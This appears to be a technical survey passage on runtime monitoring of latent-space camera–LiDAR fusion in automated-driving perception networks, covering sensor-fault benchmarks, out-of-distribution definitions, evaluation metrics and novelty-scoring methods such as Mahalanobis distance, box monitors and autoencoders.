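# Runtime Monitoring of Latent-Space Sensor Fusion in Deep Perception Networks

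## How sensor data are combined inside a network, and how that fails

A perception network is a neural network trained to identify nearby objects from sensor data and estimate each one's position, size and orientation. Automated vehicles usually carry several kinds of sensor because each kind has gaps. Cameras record colour and texture but do not measure distance directly. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses, which gives accurate distances but only a sparse cloud of points with little detail for identifying objects. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) notes that radar keeps working in rain, fog and darkness.

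Engineers therefore combine the sensors, which is called fusion. Many current designs do this inside the network, among the numbers it computes between its sensor input and its output. These numbers are called latent features, or the latent representation, and merging several sensors at that level is called latent-space fusion. This makes the system harder to vouch for, because a person can see mud on the lens in a photograph or a misplaced box around a car, but can't spot errors in latent features by looking at them. A runtime monitor, a component that runs beside the perception network and raises an alarm when the result is unsafe to rely on, has to check the features statistically. Its designer needs to know how the features are produced and what can corrupt them.

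### One frame through a camera and LiDAR detector

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual reference design in *BEVFusion*, a name another group also used for a detector. The design places camera and LiDAR features on a common bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid of the ground around the vehicle, so that matching camera and LiDAR cells describe the same patch of road.

nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. One frame contains six camera images, which together cover the full circle around the car, and a point cloud from a 32-beam LiDAR. The figures below are settings from *GraphBEV++* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) for its detector, which is built on the BEVFusion code.

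Data from each type of sensor first pass through a separate part of the network, called a branch. The camera branch shrinks every image to 256 by 704 pixels and converts it into a coarser grid of feature vectors. The LiDAR branch sorts the points into boxes 7.5 cm wide and 20 cm high and applies three-dimensional convolutions to the boxes.

Both sets of features then go onto the ground grid. For LiDAR this is easy, since every feature already has a position, and the branch only has to flatten the vertical axis. A camera feature has a direction but no distance. The network therefore estimates, for each image location $u$, a set of weights $p_u(d)$ over possible depths $d$, here from 1 to 60 m in steps of half a metre. It multiplies the image feature $c_u$ by each weight, spreads the products along the line of sight, and adds up whatever lands in the same ground cell:

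$$\tilde F_{cam}(\text{cell}) = \sum_{(u,d)\,\to\,\text{cell}} p_u(d)\, c_u$$

With cells 0.3 m wide and a range of 54 m in each direction, the camera grid has 360 by 360 cells.

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) writes the camera and lidar grids as $\tilde F_{cam} \in \mathbb{R}^{H\times W\times C_{cam}}$ and $\tilde F_{lid} \in \mathbb{R}^{H\times W\times C_{lid}}$. Each grid has $H \times W$ cells, and $C_{cam}$ and $C_{lid}$ are how many numbers each cell stores. BEVFusion stacks the two grids (concatenation), and a convolutional encoder processes the stack. The last part of the network, called the head, then outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence.

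The first layer after stacking shows why a fault becomes hard to trace. If one ignores neighbouring cells, the layer computes

$$h = \sigma\,(W_{lid} f_{lid} + W_{cam} f_{cam} + b)$$

for each cell, where $f_{lid}$ and $f_{cam}$ are the two sensors' features, the $W$ matrices and $b$ hold learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Suppose that the camera feature is wrong by an amount $\delta$. The sum inside the brackets shifts by $W_{cam}\delta$, and every later layer receives only the result. No part of $h$ belongs to the camera any more. A real convolution also takes in the surrounding cells, so each further layer carries the error outwards. All the while the features keep their expected size and format, and a conventional check on the signal (is the camera connected, does the data packet have the right length) would pass.

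The branches can also contaminate each other before they meet. According to Song and colleagues, BEVFusion projects LiDAR points into the camera images to help with the depth estimate. A LiDAR point $(P_x, P_y, P_z)$ lands on pixel $(u,v)$ according to

$$z_c\,[u, v, 1]^T = h\,K\,[R\;\,T]\,[P_x, P_y, P_z, 1]^T$$

where $z_c$ is its depth, $h$ is now a scale factor, $K$ describes the camera's optics, and $R$ and $T$ give the rotation and shift between the two sensors. If $R$ is slightly off, a pixel on the edge of a car receives the depth of the wall behind it, and the camera features go to the wrong cells. So in this design the camera grid is not an independent witness against the LiDAR grid, which matters for any proposal to treat the branches as redundant safety channels.

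### Merging earlier, later, or by attention

Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, distinguish three places to fuse sensor data. Early fusion joins the data before much processing, for instance by attaching a label computed from the image to each LiDAR point. Late fusion runs a nearly complete detector on each sensor's data and reconciles the two lists of candidate boxes. Deep fusion, their term for BEVFusion's method, merges encoded features. Late fusion suits a monitor best because both lists use plain units (metres, object classes) that a simple program can compare. But it discards much evidence, since an object that leaves only a faint trace in each sensor's data may never become a box in either list.

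Attention changes how the features meet. Essl and colleagues test a variant in which LiDAR features look up camera features:

$$F_{in} = \tilde F_{lid} + \gamma\, W_o\, \mathrm{Attn}(W_q \tilde F_{lid},\; W_k \tilde F_{cam},\; W_v \tilde F_{cam})$$

Each LiDAR cell produces a query vector, and each camera cell produces a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much of that camera cell's value flows into the LiDAR cell, and $\gamma$, a learned number between 0 and 1, scales the total. Unlike a convolution, which applies the same learned weights to every frame and combines each cell only with its near neighbours, attention computes new weights for each frame and can draw on any part of the camera grid. This makes it somewhat tolerant of features that have shifted sideways, but it also means that corrupted LiDAR features distort the matching and bring in the wrong camera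 evidence, even when the images are good.

Other designs do not build a camera grid in this way. TransFusion starts from object candidates in the LiDAR data and uses each one to select image features. BEVFormer places query points in 3D space, projects them onto the images and samples the features there, so it still relies on $R$ and $T$.

A low attention or gating weight on a sensor, such as the camera, does not necessarily mean that the sensor is faulty. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on module that weighs alternative versions of the LiDAR features at each location and passes a summary of those weights to the detector. The paper states that this summary is an internal feature and not a calibrated indicator of sensor health.

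### What sensor faults cost

A monitor for such a network may have to detect seven kinds of fault. Four start in the sensors: a sensor is missing, degraded, or miscalibrated, or its data arrive with a time offset. The other three, which can occur even when every sensor works properly, are an unfamiliar object or scene, an ordinary error on familiar data, and a deliberately manipulated input.

Most studies of the sensor faults measure the loss in mean average precision, or mAP. A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and with a lower confidence cut-off it finds more of the real objects but also produces more wrong boxes. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of the share of boxes that are right against the share of real objects found. mAP is the mean of AP over object classes. nuScenes counts a box as right if its centre lies close enough to the true centre, and averages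 the score over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. KITTI, an older driving dataset, requires a 70% overlap with the true box for cars. nuScenes also has a composite score, NDS, in which mAP makes up half and errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes make up the rest.

The table gives losses for detectors without special protection. All values are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column is the change relative to clean data.

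| Fault | Detector | Test and severity | Clean | With fault | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera missing | BEVFusion | nuScenes, camera removed | 66.9 mAP | 56.4 | −16% | Essl and colleagues |
| LiDAR missing | BEVFusion | nuScenes, LiDAR removed | 66.9 mAP | 1.1 | −98% | Essl and colleagues |
| Snow | Focals Conv-F | KITTI-C, mean of 5 severities | 85.9 car AP | 34.6 | −60% | Thai and colleagues |
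| Fog | Focals Conv-F | KITTI-C, mean of 5 severities | 85.9 car AP | 45.1 | −48% | Thai and colleagues |
| Fog | MVX-Net | KITTI-C, mean of 5 severities | 78.6 car AP | 63.0 | −20% | Thai and colleagues |
| Misalignment | BEVFusion | nuScenes-C, mean of 5 severities | 68.5 mAP | 60.8 | −11% | Song and colleagues |
| Misalignment | BEVFormer-M | nuScenes-C, mean of 5 severities | 70.9 mAP | 63.2 | −11% | Song and colleagues |
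| Misalignment | TransFusion | nuScenes-C, mean of 5 severities | 67.3 mAP | 66.4 | −1% | Song and colleagues |
| Time offset | BEVFusion | MultiCorrupt, severity 3 of 3 | 70.3 NDS | 46.8 | −34% | Essl and colleagues |

Without LiDAR, BEVFusion finds almost nothing, even with six working cameras. The images still contain useful information, since UniBEV, a detector designed for changing sensor combinations, reaches 35 mAP from cameras alone in the same comparison. Kårefjärds and colleagues found a similar failure in 2023. When they cut the LiDAR from 32 layers to one, TransFusion fell to 2.2 mAP, while a camera-only detector scored 29.8 on the same dataset. A fused network can therefore perform far worse than a network that uses only the working sensor. The size of the loss depends heavily on training. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a detector trained with sensors dropped at random keeps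 67% of its mAP without LiDAR.

LiDAR faults are usually more damaging than camera faults. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares several detectors trained on clean nuScenes data, and all of them lose more accuracy when the LiDAR data are corrupted than when the images are.

A degraded sensor can do more harm than an absent one. In tests by Essl and colleagues, BEVFusion scores 53.6 NDS with the camera removed, but only 34.5 under the strongest of three levels of what they label camera fog. If the fog affects only the images, as the label suggests, the network would have done better without the camera. The score drops modestly from 64.8 to 59.8 between the first two fog levels, then steeply to 34.5 at the third. Reducing the number of LiDAR beams lowers the score more steadily, from 63.4 to 48.2 to 30.5. A monitor that checks only whether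 each sensor is delivering data would miss all six of these cases.

Averages hide how much the effect varies between corruptions. Focals Conv-F loses about 14% of its car AP on average across the 20 kinds of corruption in KITTI-C. Crosstalk between LiDAR units barely lowers its AP (from 85.9 to 85.8), while snow, rain and fog each reduce it by about half or more. How dangerous a fault is also depends on the network. Of the two detectors in the table, Focals Conv-F is better on clean data but clearly worse in fog.

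Calibration errors and time offsets put evidence in the wrong cell. A rotation error of one degree moves an object at 50 m sideways by about 0.9 m, or three cells. If a car approaches at 20 m/s and the camera lags the LiDAR by 50 ms, the two sensors place it 1 m apart. Song and colleagues trace such errors to imperfect calibration at the factory or workshop, vibration, loose mounts, and sensors that do not record at the same instant. TransFusion degrades little in their test, which fits the argument that attention does not depend rigidly on the projection. But TransFusion lost 54% of its mAP when Kårefjärds and colleagues reduced the LiDAR to four layers, while the convolution-based BEVFusion they tested lost 22%. Attention therefore seems to make a detector less sensitive to misalignment but more sensitive to sparse LiDAR data. Misalignment can also affect detectors that do not fuse sensor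 types. StreamPETR, which uses only cameras, drops from 45.0 to 40.8 mAP in the same test by Song and colleagues.

These figures do not transfer well from one benchmark to another. Misalignment between the sensors lowers BEVFusion's NDS by about 8% on nuScenes-C and about 29% on MultiCorrupt, averaged over the severities of each, because the two benchmarks add different amounts of error under much the same name. Thai and colleagues note more generally that corruption recipes, severity levels and evaluation code all differ. The faults are also simulated. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a typical recipe in which fog alters the images and deletes LiDAR points according to range, snow adds false points, and night changes only the images. Most of these conditions affect both sensors at once, which is realistic but causes difficulty for any monitor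 that uses one sensor to check the other. These tests do not show whether real fog produces the same features as simulated fog.

### Faults with healthy sensors

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish two ways a scene can be unfamiliar. In the first, an object belongs to no class the network knows. Their example is a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images whose labels do not include dogs, so the network cannot label it correctly. In the second, the class is known but the appearance or situation is new, as with an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when all the training images were taken in summer. A backup sensor or a noise filter can help with a dirty lens, but neither helps much with an overturned truck.

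Ordinary errors occur without an unusual cause. A network may have learned accidental patterns in its training data, or may lack the capacity to make some distinction, and it then fails on a street that resembles thousands it has processed before. BEVFusion's score of 67 to 69 mAP on clean data implies that such errors are common, although many involve distant objects or small displacements that would never affect the driving. Ordinary errors are difficult for a monitor to detect because the input looks normal.

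Manipulated inputs are inputs that an attacker has modified to make the network fail with high confidence. The modification can be physical, and Ferreira and colleagues cite black lines painted on a road so that a network takes them for lane markings. They expect such inputs to fool general-purpose monitors too, and recommend a dedicated defence. This seems right, because an attacker who knows the monitor can design inputs to fool both it and the network.

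### ODD, training distribution and model scope

People loosely describe all these situations as inputs the system was not made for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three regions that this phrase covers.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of specified conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as city streets in daylight without snow. Engineers write it down, and often they can check it with ordinary instruments like a clock, a position fix or a rain sensor. The training distribution is the population of data from which the training examples came, and an input unlike that population is out-of-distribution (OOD). Nobody writes this region down; one can only estimate it from examples. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given network is correct enough for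 its task,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) \text{ is acceptable}\}$$

and, as the subscript indicates, it belongs to one particular network $f$. Retrain the network and the scope moves, even if the ODD and the data stay the same. Membership is also unknowable during operation, because it depends on the true answer.

The overturned truck from the earlier example, lying on a dry city street at noon, is inside the ODD because the specification covers those conditions. It is outside the training distribution if every truck in the data stood on its wheels. Whether it is inside the model scope depends on the network. One detector may still place a large box around it based on the LiDAR points, while another may output nothing. A pedestrian whom the detector misses on a familiar street is inside the ODD and the training distribution but outside the model scope.

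Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as lying wholly within the operational design domain (ODD), because safety authorities recommend collecting data that match the ODD. They concede that this is a choice, and in the runway-image dataset they used in their own experiment, only about 64% of the training images fell inside the ODD they had specified.

From these definitions, Dario and colleagues propose that a monitor which reads a network's internal features or outputs should count as a detector of inputs outside the model scope. It should be tested on whether it flags the network's errors, whether or not the inputs are labelled OOD. Only monitors that look at the input data alone would keep the OOD name. Internal features mix information about the input with information about how the network handled it, so an unusual value may mean a strange scene or a misreading of a normal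 one. The proposal affects how to read most of the research on latent-space monitors, because many methods presented as OOD detectors work on these features.

There is a strong case for judging a monitor by whether it detects wrong results, because those are what endanger people. A monitor that scores well by flagging harmless novelty will stop the car for no reason. Ferreira and colleagues reach the same view, observing that some out-of-distribution data are harmless and some in-distribution data are unsafe.

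The proposal, however, needs a definition of error. This was simple in the runway experiment because each image contained exactly one runway, so any missed or spurious box made the whole image a failure. A street scene may hold twenty objects. If a detector misses each with a probability of 5%, independently, then about 64% of frames contain at least one miss, and a monitor that flagged them all would be useless. Somebody has to decide which errors count, perhaps only those on nearby objects in the vehicle's path, and that decision changes every later result. The test also has to be repeated for each new version of the network. Finally, a score based on errors depends on the mixture of errors in the test data, which is why Ferreira and colleagues, who also want monitors judged by errors, insist that the test data include every kind of threat identified in the safety analysis. The OOD labels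 are still useful for choosing those data.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can check a plain network with one input at three places. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) labels them as the input $x$, the latent representation $z = \Phi(x)$ and the output $y = \Psi(z)$, where $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are the first and second parts of the network. Input monitors can reject an obviously bad image before the network processes it, but they have trouble with subtle problems and don't account for how the particular network will respond. Output monitors are easy to add because they don't need access to the network's internals, and they can check whether bounding boxes have plausible sizes or persist from one frame to the next. Their weakness is that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Monitors of latent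 features have the most information to use, but they often require more computation.

Schotschneider and colleagues credit this last group with the broadest coverage of the three, across ordinary errors, OOD inputs and attacks. They based this rating on a review of published methods, not on a common test, and the methods are mostly for image classification or camera-based detection. Of the sixteen methods they list, one is for LiDAR detectors and none monitors a camera-LiDAR fusion network. Results from this literature are therefore only a starting point for fusion networks.

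Fusion gives a monitor more places to read from. The monitor can tap the camera grid $\tilde F_{cam}$ and the LiDAR grid $\tilde F_{lid}$ before the merge, the fused features after it, and the boxes at the end. A tap before the merge can indicate which sensor is at fault, at least where the branches do not share data, and lets the monitor compare the two grids. But it does not show whether the rest of the network will handle the fault correctly. A tap after the merge reads the features the head uses, but an alarm there does not identify the faulty sensor. Because each grid cell corresponds to a place on the road, an alarm at any tap can include a location.

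### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor usually produces a score for each frame and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, whatever its input. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames and the detector fails on 100 of them under some agreed definition of failure.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Detector does not fail | 90 | 810 | 900 |

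Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, here 80/100 or 80%. The term can also mean the share of real objects that a detector finds, but from here on it refers to the monitor. The false alarm rate is the share of failure-free frames that the monitor flags, here 90/900 or 10%. Even a 10% rate can be too high for use on the road, because at ten frames per second it means about one false alarm every second of normal driving.

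The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how often the detector fails, as well as on the monitor's recall and false alarm rate. In the table, 80 of the 170 alarms are genuine, or 47%. If the detector failed on only 10 frames in 1,000, with the same recall and false alarm rate, 8 of 107 alarms would be genuine, or about 7%. Test sets full of artificial fog therefore make a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use, where failures are rarer.

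Both recall and the false alarm rate depend on the threshold. To compare scores without choosing one, researchers use the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. With $n_1$ failures and $n_0$ non-failures, and leaving ties aside,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

where $s_i$ is the score of failure $i$, $s_j$ is the score of non-failure $j$, and the bracket counts 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it does not. Take three failures with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four non-failures with 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs, ten are in the right order, which gives 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

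The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no vehicle could use, so two monitors with the same AUROC may differ widely at a false alarm rate of 1%. It also depends on what the test counts as a failure. A score that separates foggy frames from clear ones almost perfectly has an AUROC near 1 if the frames are labelled by fog, but its AUROC may be close to 0.5 if the same frames are labelled by whether the detector missed a pedestrian.

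## Scoring how unusual an internal representation is

The table of 1,000 frames relied on every frame having a score. Engineers can produce such a score without examples of failure. They run the trained network over its own training data, record the latent features, and fit a statistical description of them. A new frame's novelty score measures how far its features lie from that description. The steps are choosing a layer, compressing its output to a short vector, fitting the description, and scoring new frames. The first two steps limit what the score can respond to, whatever formula is used afterward.

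### Choosing a layer and compressing its output

A monitor can read a fusion network's features from either branch or after they are merged, and at different depths. Early layers preserve fine spatial detail, much of it irrelevant to the task, while late layers retain mainly the information used to predict boxes. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested features from three depths of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint and got their best results from the two earlier ones. They trained their monitor on labelled missed detections, so the ranking may not hold for a score that measures only novelty.

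A raw feature map is too large to describe statistically. The 360 by 360 camera grid from the earlier example, with 100 numbers per cell, would hold 13 million numbers. The simplest compression averages each channel over the whole grid, a channel being one of the numbers stored in every cell:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F_{ij,c}$$

From here on, $z$ means this compressed vector and $d$ its length.

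Suppose a crate measuring 1.2 by 0.9 m has fallen onto the road. It covers 12 of the 129,600 cells. Even if it shifts a channel by 10 units in each of them, the channel's average over all cells changes by less than 0.001. A bus entering the scene covers about 330 cells, so ordinary traffic changes the average far more than the crate does. Fog alters nearly every cell a little, so its effect still shows in the average. A global average is therefore much better for detecting weather and sensor faults than small unknown objects.

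Averaging over a coarse grid keeps some of the layout. Averaging each quarter separately makes the crate's effect four times larger, which is still tiny, but it also keeps a fault on one side of the car from being averaged with healthy data from the other. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared three summaries for LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images: channel means, means with standard deviations, and a 2 by 2 grid of averages. On the BEV features, the 2 by 2 grid had the strongest association with map errors. For the image features, they kept the seven cameras separate and used only the lower half of the grid, where most of the road appears.

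Other statistics preserve different information. Yatbaz and colleagues store five per channel (mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles), which turns 640 channels into 3,200 numbers in under a millisecond on a fast graphics processor. The maximum can register a single small object, but only if the object's response exceeds that of every car in the frame, and it doesn't record where the object is. The crate hardly changes the 95th percentile, since about 6,500 cells lie above it anyway.

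Rescaling also loses information. Yatbaz and colleagues scale each layer's vector to length 1 so that no layer dominates. But *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) reports that familiar features tend to lie farther from the origin than unfamiliar ones, and scaling every vector to the same length removes this difference.

### Mahalanobis distance

The most obvious description of normal features treats them one at a time. Engineers record the mean and standard deviation of each feature and raise an alarm when any value lies more than three standard deviations from its mean. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that this ignores how features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes that into account:

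$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features.

Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 1.8\,z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{0.19}$$

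For the point (1.5, 1.5) this gives 0.45/0.19, or 2.4. For (1.5, −1.5) it gives 8.55/0.19, or 45. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of normal points score below 9.2, so the second point's score is far above the normal range. Yet both points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and both lie well inside a box of plus or minus 2 on each axis. Their scores differ because the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal on which the two features agree but only 0.1 across it, which puts the second point 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

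Lee, Lee, Lee and Shin applied this distance to neural network features in 2018. Their version for classifiers computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then takes the distance to the nearest class. A street scene has no single class, so a monitor for whole frames would normally use one mean, while the class version suits individual objects. Later refinements include *MahaVar* (2026), which adds a term for how much the distances to the different classes vary.

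The distance takes little computation but is hard to fit. With 256 features, the mean and covariance come to about 33,000 numbers, and each frame needs about 65,000 multiplications. The distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which exists only if there are more training frames than features. For the 3,200 numbers in *TRIM*, the covariance matrix would have 5.1 million distinct entries, but that study had only about 22,500 training frames, many of them near-duplicates from the same 560 short scenes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test framework for novelty detectors in reinforcement learning, lists the method's main limitations as sensitivity to the covariance estimate and the assumption that the data is roughly elliptical.

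Engineers therefore often shorten the vector first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the training data vary most. This can discard the evidence that a point is unusual. In the two-feature example, reducing the data to one direction keeps 95% of the variance but puts the suspicious point (1.5, −1.5) exactly on the mean. Scoring the discarded part separately avoids this problem.

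A distance score can also fail, less obviously, when features move towards the centre. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of brain-wave recordings, found that the Mahalanobis distance did better than several other scores on three kinds of signal change. It did worse than chance when a filter removed slow waves from the signal, meaning that altered recordings tended to look more normal than unaltered ones. The filter may have removed variety and left features close to the average. Fog could have a similar effect in a driving network if it weakens the activations.

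A lower limit on the score $D^2$ would help catch frames with unusually low scores, which an ordinary one-sided alarm would miss. For Gaussian features, $D^2$ has a mean of $d$, the number of features, and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. With 128 features, normal frames average 128 with a standard deviation of 16, so a score of 60 is as suspicious as a score of 196.

The limit of 9.2 also depends on the Gaussian assumption. Cheng and colleagues suggest Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. For $d$ features, it implies that at most a fraction $d/t$ of normal points can have $D^2$ of $t$ or more. With two features, the limit must be 200 to guarantee that 99% of normal points fall below it, and the point that scored 45 would pass. A bound that holds for every distribution is too loose to be of much use here, so the practical alternative is to measure the limit on held-out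 normal frames.

### Mixtures and nearest neighbours

One ellipse describes driving data badly if the data form several groups, such as motorway, city street and night. A Gaussian mixture uses $K$ ellipses, each with a weight $\pi_k$, and scores a frame by how improbable it is:

$$s(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

With $K=1$ this equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant.

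Advani and colleagues standardise the features, reduce them to 128 dimensions with PCA, and fit a mixture of 32 or 64 components, choosing the number by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Each component has a diagonal covariance matrix, so it ignores correlation between features. PCA makes this more acceptable because it removes correlation across the data as a whole, though not within each component. With 64 components, the model stores about 16,400 numbers. They fit it on 90% of the recordings and keep the other 10% for calibration, splitting by recording so that neighbouring frames never end up in both sets.

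That precaution matters because the fit may place a very narrow mixture component on near-identical frames, such as the dozens recorded while a car waits at a red light. Other frames from the same wait then look extremely normal, and testing on them would make the monitor seem better than it is. The number of components and the starting point of the fit can also change the result.

Nearest-neighbour scores do without a fitted shape. The monitor stores the training vectors themselves and measures the distance to the closest ones:

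$$s(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(z)} \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2$$

where $N_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ closest stored vectors. Dario and colleagues cite *Out-of-distribution detection with deep nearest neighbors*, by Sun, Ming, Zhu and Li, as the source for deep features. Yatbaz and colleagues use a version with $k=50$ as a baseline, and store only frames in which the detector missed nothing.

The memory and time needed for a nearest-neighbour search grow with the training set. Storing about 19,500 vectors of 3,200 numbers takes roughly 250 MB, and comparing each frame with all of them requires computing 62 million squared differences. Long vectors also weaken the score, because many irrelevant features contribute to every distance and make near neighbours harder to distinguish from distant ones.

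The choice of $k$ determines how many similar stored frames an input needs to look normal. A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames, so with $k=50$, a harmless situation that occurs in only one training scene has too few close neighbours and will still look somewhat novel. With $k=1$, a single odd frame in the store makes similar frames look normal.

### Boxes and on-off patterns

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computing that proves properties of programs, prefer descriptions without probabilities. A box monitor records the smallest and largest value of each feature over the training data and widens the range by a small margin $\delta$:

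$$m_i = \min_{z \in \text{training}} z_i - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_{z \in \text{training}} z_i + \delta$$

The monitor raises an alarm if any feature leaves the range it had in the training data, so no training frame causes an alarm. Cheng and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from about the same time, one by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling and one by a group that included Cheng.

Engineers can also use the box to try to prove that the later layers produce no unsafe output for any vector inside it. The monitor then checks during driving that each vector stays inside the box. This works only if the box limits every value that enters those layers. A box around compressed averages does not support the proof, because many different feature maps share the same averages.

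The box's main weakness shows in the two-feature example, where it accepts (1.5, −1.5). Boxes can also be too strict. After $n$ independent training frames, a new normal frame falls outside the training range of any given feature with probability $2/(n+1)$. With 3,200 features and 20,000 training frames, a normal frame has 0.32 violations on average if the margin is negligible. Hashemi and colleagues, whom Cheng and colleagues cite, therefore raise an alarm only when the number of violations exceeds a tolerance.

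Several small boxes fit the data better than one large box. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem cluster the training vectors and then build a box for each cluster. In the example, one box from −2 to 0.5 on both axes and another from −0.5 to 2 cover most of the normal points and exclude (1.5, −1.5). Schotschneider and colleagues describe Box Abstraction Monitors, a 2024 successor for object detection that performed strongly on two driving datasets with little extra computation. The method monitors the fully connected layers of a camera detector, so its results don't show how well boxes would work on a BEV grid.

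Binary activation patterns simplify further. The monitor turns each feature into one bit, 1 if the value exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ (often zero) and 0 otherwise, and stores every pattern that occurs in training. At run time it measures how many bits separate the new pattern from the closest stored one, and raises an alarm if

$$\min_{b' \in \text{stored}} \mathrm{Hamming}\big(b(z),\,b'\big) > \kappa$$

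Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed this in 2018. They stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, which is a compressed graph. A lookup takes at most one step per feature, but the graph can grow large. Olber and colleagues (2023) stored the patterns as plain arrays and compared them in parallel on a graphics processor. They also extended the method to convolutional layers by pooling each channel to one value and setting its threshold at a percentile.

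Recording only one bit per feature discards all magnitudes. About 7% of the training points in the example have a positive first value and a negative second one, nearly all of them close to zero. The point (1.5, −1.5) has the same pattern, so the monitor accepts it. With hundreds of features the opposite problem appears, because most normal frames produce a pattern that no training frame had. The monitor's decisions then depend mostly on the tolerance $\kappa$, which has to be set from data. A later extension uses two bits per feature to record four ranges instead of two, but the number of differing bits then lacks a clear physical meaning.

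### Autoencoder reconstruction

An autoencoder is a second, small network that squeezes the vector $z$ through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it only on normal data and use the rebuilding error as the score:

$$s(z) = \lVert z - g(h(z)) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ compresses and $g$ rebuilds. The expectation is that the network rebuilds unfamiliar vectors badly because it never practised on them. In an early example, which Cheng and colleagues describe, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed the reconstruction error of an image into an out-of-distribution detector together with the classifier's features and its class probabilities. Asad and colleagues (2024), according to Schotschneider and colleagues, combine the error with a check on the distribution of the middle layer's values, and tested this on small pictures of digits, clothes and household objects.

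An autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well, which *OOD-RL-Bench* gives as the method's main limitation. A linear autoencoder with a single middle value, trained on the two-feature example, learns the diagonal. It rebuilds (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0), with a large error of 4.5, but it rebuilds (6, 6) perfectly, although no training point lies anywhere near it. A wider middle layer makes the problem worse, because a network that can copy every input produces no reconstruction error. Checking the middle values as well, as Asad and colleagues do, would catch (6, 6).

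### Comparing the methods

The table gives approximate resource requirements for 256 features and 20,000 training frames, assuming four bytes per number. The last two columns show each method's results on the two-feature example.

| Method | Memory | Work per frame | (1.5, −1.5) | (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 130 kB | 65,000 multiplications | flags | flags |
| Mixture, 64 diagonal components | 130 kB | 16,000 squared differences | flags | flags |
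| Nearest neighbours, plain search | 20 MB | 5 million squared differences | flags | flags |
| Single box | 2 kB | 512 comparisons | accepts | flags |
| Binary patterns, exact match | 0.6 MB | 5 million bit comparisons | accepts | accepts |
| Autoencoder, 32 middle values | 70 kB | 16,000 multiplications | flags (linear, one middle value) | accepts (same) |

A computer that already runs a fusion network has the resources to run most of these methods too. The example favours the first three, but it uses only two well-behaved features, and real representations vary. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) tested Mahalanobis scores on many image networks and found that performance depends strongly on the representation and how one normalises it.

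Better tuning can also only help so much. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the best distance measure depends on the unfamiliar data, which nobody has when fitting the monitor. Only a few feature dimensions separate a given kind of novelty from normal data, and nobody can tell which ones from the training set alone. The brain-wave study is consistent with this argument, since one score did best on some changes and failed on another. A sensible precaution is to run two scores that take little compute and have different weaknesses, though this produces more false alarms if either score can raise the alarm on its own.

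A high novelty score does not mean that the network is wrong. In driving tests by Advani and colleagues and by Yatbaz and colleagues, novelty scores ranked real errors with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.73.

### Scoring each object instead of the whole frame

Averaging over a whole frame can hide a single unusual object, such as a fallen crate. If the detector has drawn a box around the object, a monitor can score the features at that location separately. The driving software can then respond to one suspect object without treating the whole scene as unreliable.

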